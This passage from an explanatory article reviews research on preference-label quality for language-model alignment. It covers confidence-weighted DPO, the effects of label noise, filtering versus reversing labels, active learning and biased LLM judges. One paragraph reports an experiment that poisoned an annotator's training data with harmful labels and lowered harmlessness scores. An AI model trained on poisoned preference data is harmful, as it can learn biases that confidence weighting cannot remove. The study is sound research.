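| σ(m) | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 69.4% |
| m, at most 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 68.4% |
| 0.2m, at most 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1 | 70.1% |

Every formula gives a more confident label at least as much weight as a less confident one, so the differences come from the size of the weights or from chance. Chance is a serious possibility because each figure comes from a single training run, and in the paper's main tests the standard deviation across thirds of the test set was often 2 to 4 points. To test whether better calibration helps, one could fit a temperature to held-out human labels, divide m by it and train again. The order of the labels would stay the same, so any reliable gain would come from better calibration.

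### Where the gain came from

Afzali and colleagues compared CW-PO with two baselines that train on the same 70% of pairs. One baseline uses the original human labels, and the other, an earlier method by Tao and Li, uses a small model's labels without weighting them. The tests covered three datasets, two pairs of small and large models, and three training losses: DPO, robust DPO and IPO (a variant of DPO with a squared loss). On average, the evaluator preferred the trained model's response 69.1% of the time with CW-PO, 65.8% with human labels and 65.7% with unweighted labels.

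CW-PO used only 30% of the human labels, yet it also beat DPO trained on all of them in seven of eight comparisons. The average gain was 2.4 points for OPT-1.3B and 5.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

CW-PO's lead over unweighted labels doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because the two methods also train their annotators differently. Tao and Li's method uses DPO to train its annotator, a small model. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, annotators trained that way agreed with people on about 52% of pairs, 11 percentage points less than CW-PO's annotators. Better labels could explain much of the gap.

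That 52% also raises doubts about the evaluation. On HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-14B scored 81.4% after DPO training on the unweighted labels and 78.8% after training on human labels. If labels that barely agree with human labels train a model that scores as well, the test is a poor measure of how well a method recovers human preferences.

The evaluator may also share a bias with CW-PO. For two of the three datasets, it was a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, whose developers kept many training pairs because another reward model was confident about them. It could therefore favour the clear-cut distinctions that CW-PO emphasises. No human judged the results, but GPT-4 is a more independent evaluator on HH-RLHF and TL;DR, where it gave CW-PO an average win rate of 70.3%, compared with 66.0% for human labels. It is less independent on UltraFeedback, where the labels that the paper treats as human came from GPT-4's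 own scores. The printed prompt always puts the trained model's response first, which may raise all the win rates, but there is no obvious reason this would favour CW-PO.

The weights can't correct a bias that the annotator has learned. Afzali and colleagues added deliberately harmful labels to the annotator's training data. As the share of harmful labels rose from 5% to 20%, the larger model's score on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1%.

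The annotator also did badly on unfamiliar responses. When it labelled new responses that Qwen2.5-3B generated during training, the score on HH-RLHF was 55.1%, compared with 73.3% on the fixed dataset. A dedicated reward model of about the same size reached 85.3% with newly generated responses, so the annotator's size alone doesn't explain the failure.

### How much harm do wrong labels do?

Dropping labels is worthwhile only if the errors removed do more harm than the loss of data. Shen and colleagues (2024) found that reward models stay accurate until 30–40% of labels are flipped, which suggests that random errors often do little harm. But they report accuracy as a share of each model's best, which can make a large drop look small because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. The lowest share was 79%, for Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF. At that share, a model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall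 to about 55%.

The finding also concerns random flips. Flips that follow a rule don't cancel out, and when Xu and colleagues flipped 20% of labels this way, Pythia-1B's accuracy under DPO fell by nearly 10 points. Shen and colleagues also didn't train a language model against their reward models. Flipped labels shrink a reward model's margins, and halving every reward has the same effect in RLHF as doubling the penalty for departing from the reference model. A reward model can therefore keep its accuracy but still produce a different language model when used for training.

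Losing data often did little harm either. Shen and colleagues found that about 10,000 pairs were enough for most RewardBench tasks, and that more pairs from the same dataset sometimes made results worse. A filter can therefore discard much of a large dataset safely, but a good result after filtering doesn't show that the discarded labels were wrong.

### Dropping labels and reversing them

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data by their effect on the trained model. They cleaned four datasets, trained Llama3-8B on each version with DPO, and scored the trained models' responses with a separate reward model. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods. The six voting models are public reward models that did well on RewardBench.

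| Treatment of the data | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of the six reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse labels that most of the six reject | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that all six reject | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
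| Keep 6,000 varied prompts, ignoring the labels | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removal by majority vote had the highest score on every dataset. Five of the methods had one version that removes suspect labels and another that reverses them, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. This fits the opening calculation, in which reversal makes the labels less accurate unless more than half of the suspect ones are wrong. Reversal turns every correct label it changes into an error, whereas removal only loses that label.

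The method in the last row is an important control because it doesn't use information about which response won. It still beat both the uncleaned data and removal by GPT-4o on three of the four datasets. Some of the benefit of cleaning may therefore come from a smaller, more varied set of prompts, or from less training on repetitive data.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that all six models reject nearly halved the score, while removing the labels that most of them reject raised it by a third. This is hard to explain by label quality, because the second group includes the first. Training runs may vary a great deal, and the table has no error bars.

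In a second test, GPT-4o judged models trained with and without the labels it had rejected. The models trained without them won or tied in 73% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only 49% on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2. GPT-4o could have favoured models trained on its own selection, but it didn't do so consistently.

### Filtering against weighting

Afzali and colleagues compared filtering with weighting. They first kept only the labels on which the small model had the largest margins. Keeping the top 30% raised the average score over three datasets from 60.8% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.7% to 70.0% for OPT-1.3B. Stricter thresholds eventually left too little data, and the best threshold differed between datasets.

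Weighting all the labels scored higher than either the top 30% or the top 40% in all six combinations of model and dataset, beating the better of the two by 0.6 to 10.6 points. This seems to confirm the calculation at the start of this section, but the baselines make that less certain. The next table shows the scores on HH-RLHF, where the paper gives two different results for training on human labels.

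| Model | Human labels, filtering tests | Best filter | Human labels, weighting tests | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 64.4% | 68.2% | 71.5% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8% | 71.3% | 71.1% | 75.2% |

The two human-label scores should be about the same, since neither involves filtering or weighting. But they differ by 7 and 9 points, which is more than weighting's lead over filtering. Filtering gained 3.8 and 9.5 points over its own baseline, while weighting lost 1.6 and gained 4.1 relative to its own. The two sets of runs probably differed in some other way, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is better.

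Until better tests exist, filtering is the safer choice for a developer who hasn't checked that the confidence values are calibrated.

### Why active learning seeks the pairs that filters discard

Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to choose which pairs to label next, and it often chooses pairs that a filter would discard. A filter estimates whether an existing label from a source of limited reliability is right, whereas active learning estimates how much the model would improve if a pair with no label yet were given one. A doubtful pair is worth labelling again if the new annotator is more reliable than the old one and the uncertainty is epistemic. Judge cascades rely on the same condition when they pass rejected pairs to a stronger judge.

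Information gain measures the epistemic part. It takes the entropy H of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of each model's own prediction:

gain = H(average of p_k) − average of H(p_k)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In both cases of the first section's example, the average prediction is 0.6, so its entropy is 0.97 bits. The gain is 0 when the two reward models agree and 0.30 bits when they give 0.9 and 0.3. Choosing pairs by entropy alone would miss this difference.

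Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested this on simulated robots and mazes, where each label compares two short stretches of movement. Their method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty about a small neural network's weights in only 200 dimensions. To choose these dimensions, it trains the network briefly and finds the directions in which the weights varied most. It keeps a normal distribution over positions along those directions and updates it after every label with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for updating estimates from noisy measurements. The method can then draw 100 reward models from the distribution to compute the information gain.

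Across 12 tasks with 60 labels each, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences at least as well as four other methods, including an ensemble of five networks, and trained about five times as fast as the ensemble. Information gain was the only one of the three active selection rules tested that did at least as well as random selection for all five methods.

Zhou and Biyik also measured calibration on one of the tasks, with three random seeds. PreferenceEKF had the lowest ECE and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the ensemble. But better calibration did not visibly improve the final behaviour. Controllers trained with each method's reward models performed about equally well, and on par with or slightly worse than one trained on the true reward. Most labels in these experiments were generated from the true reward with the Bradley-Terry formula, so there were no shared evaluator biases.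 With crowdsourced human labels, none of the methods predicted preferences well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between annotators.

### Choosing pairs for a biased judge

Selecting pairs changes their mix, which can undo a judge's calibration. For example, a judge calibrated on the whole pool will be overconfident on the selected pairs if it is less reliable on requests for advice and active learning picks mostly such requests.

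Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, therefore build the bias into the choice of pairs. In their setting, people label a separate sample, and the method chooses which other pairs the judge labels. They model the judge's margin as the human margin plus a bias term, and estimate both together. With one feature that people value and one that biases the judge, the judge's labels provide this much information about human preferences:

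I = A − C²/D

A is the information the labels would give about the valued feature if there were no bias, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how closely the two features go together. Suppose the judge labels 100 pairs, people value detail, and the judge has an unknown bias about length. If each pair counts as one unit, A and D are both 100. If the longer response is also the more detailed one in every pair, C is 100 and I is 0, because a liking for detail and a liking for length would produce the same labels. If the longer response is more detailed in 80 pairs and less detailed in 20, C is 60 and I is 64. If the pairs split evenly, C is 0 and I is 100, the same as with no bias.

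Du and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena with 17 judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They measured regret, which is how much a model trained on the estimated rewards would differ from one trained on a reference fitted to other human labels.

| Pairs chosen for the judge | Regret (thousandths) | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
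| Predictions with the highest entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Most informative, ignoring bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Most informative, allowing for bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs was much worse than choosing at random. One likely reason is that a prediction near 0.5 often comes from two similar responses, so learning which one wins reveals little. Allowing for bias reduced regret by 29%, but agreement with people rose by only 0.06 points. Because the test uses a human reference, it doesn't reward agreement with the judge. The method relies on information about which features go with the bias, which it learned from 8,575 further pairs with both human and judge labels. Those pairs don't count towards the budget, so a developer without such a collection would need many more labels than the budget includes.

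### People and models together

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used confidence both to seek pairs and to skip them, in a collection of 40 million. People first verified a small set of pairs, with permission to use search engines and to have a language model run code. A reward model trained on labels from language models then predicted the verified preferences. For each verified pair, the system retrieved k similar pairs for labelling:

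- k = 8 if the reward model got the verified pair wrong
- k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if it got the pair right with probability p

A correct prediction with 0.6 confidence brought in four new pairs, and one with 0.95 confidence brought in one pair. The system therefore selected pairs that resembled known mistakes, which is a better criterion than low confidence alone. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

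Among the tens of millions of remaining pairs, those on which the reward model had high confidence stayed in the dataset without a new label, and humans annotated no more pairs. The final training set had 26 million pairs. The Qwen3-8B version of the reward model averaged 79.3% over seven reward-model benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%.

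Liu and colleagues attribute these scores to human annotation and careful curation as well as scale, but the scores don't show how much the confidence rules contributed. Calibration probably mattered little to the first rule, since a moderate error in p changes k by only a pair or two. In the second stage, a reward model that shares a bias with the old labels will be confident about the labels that the bias produced, so those labels will pass without review. Having people review a small random sample of the high-confidence pairs would reveal such errors, which reviewing only uncertain pairs would miss.
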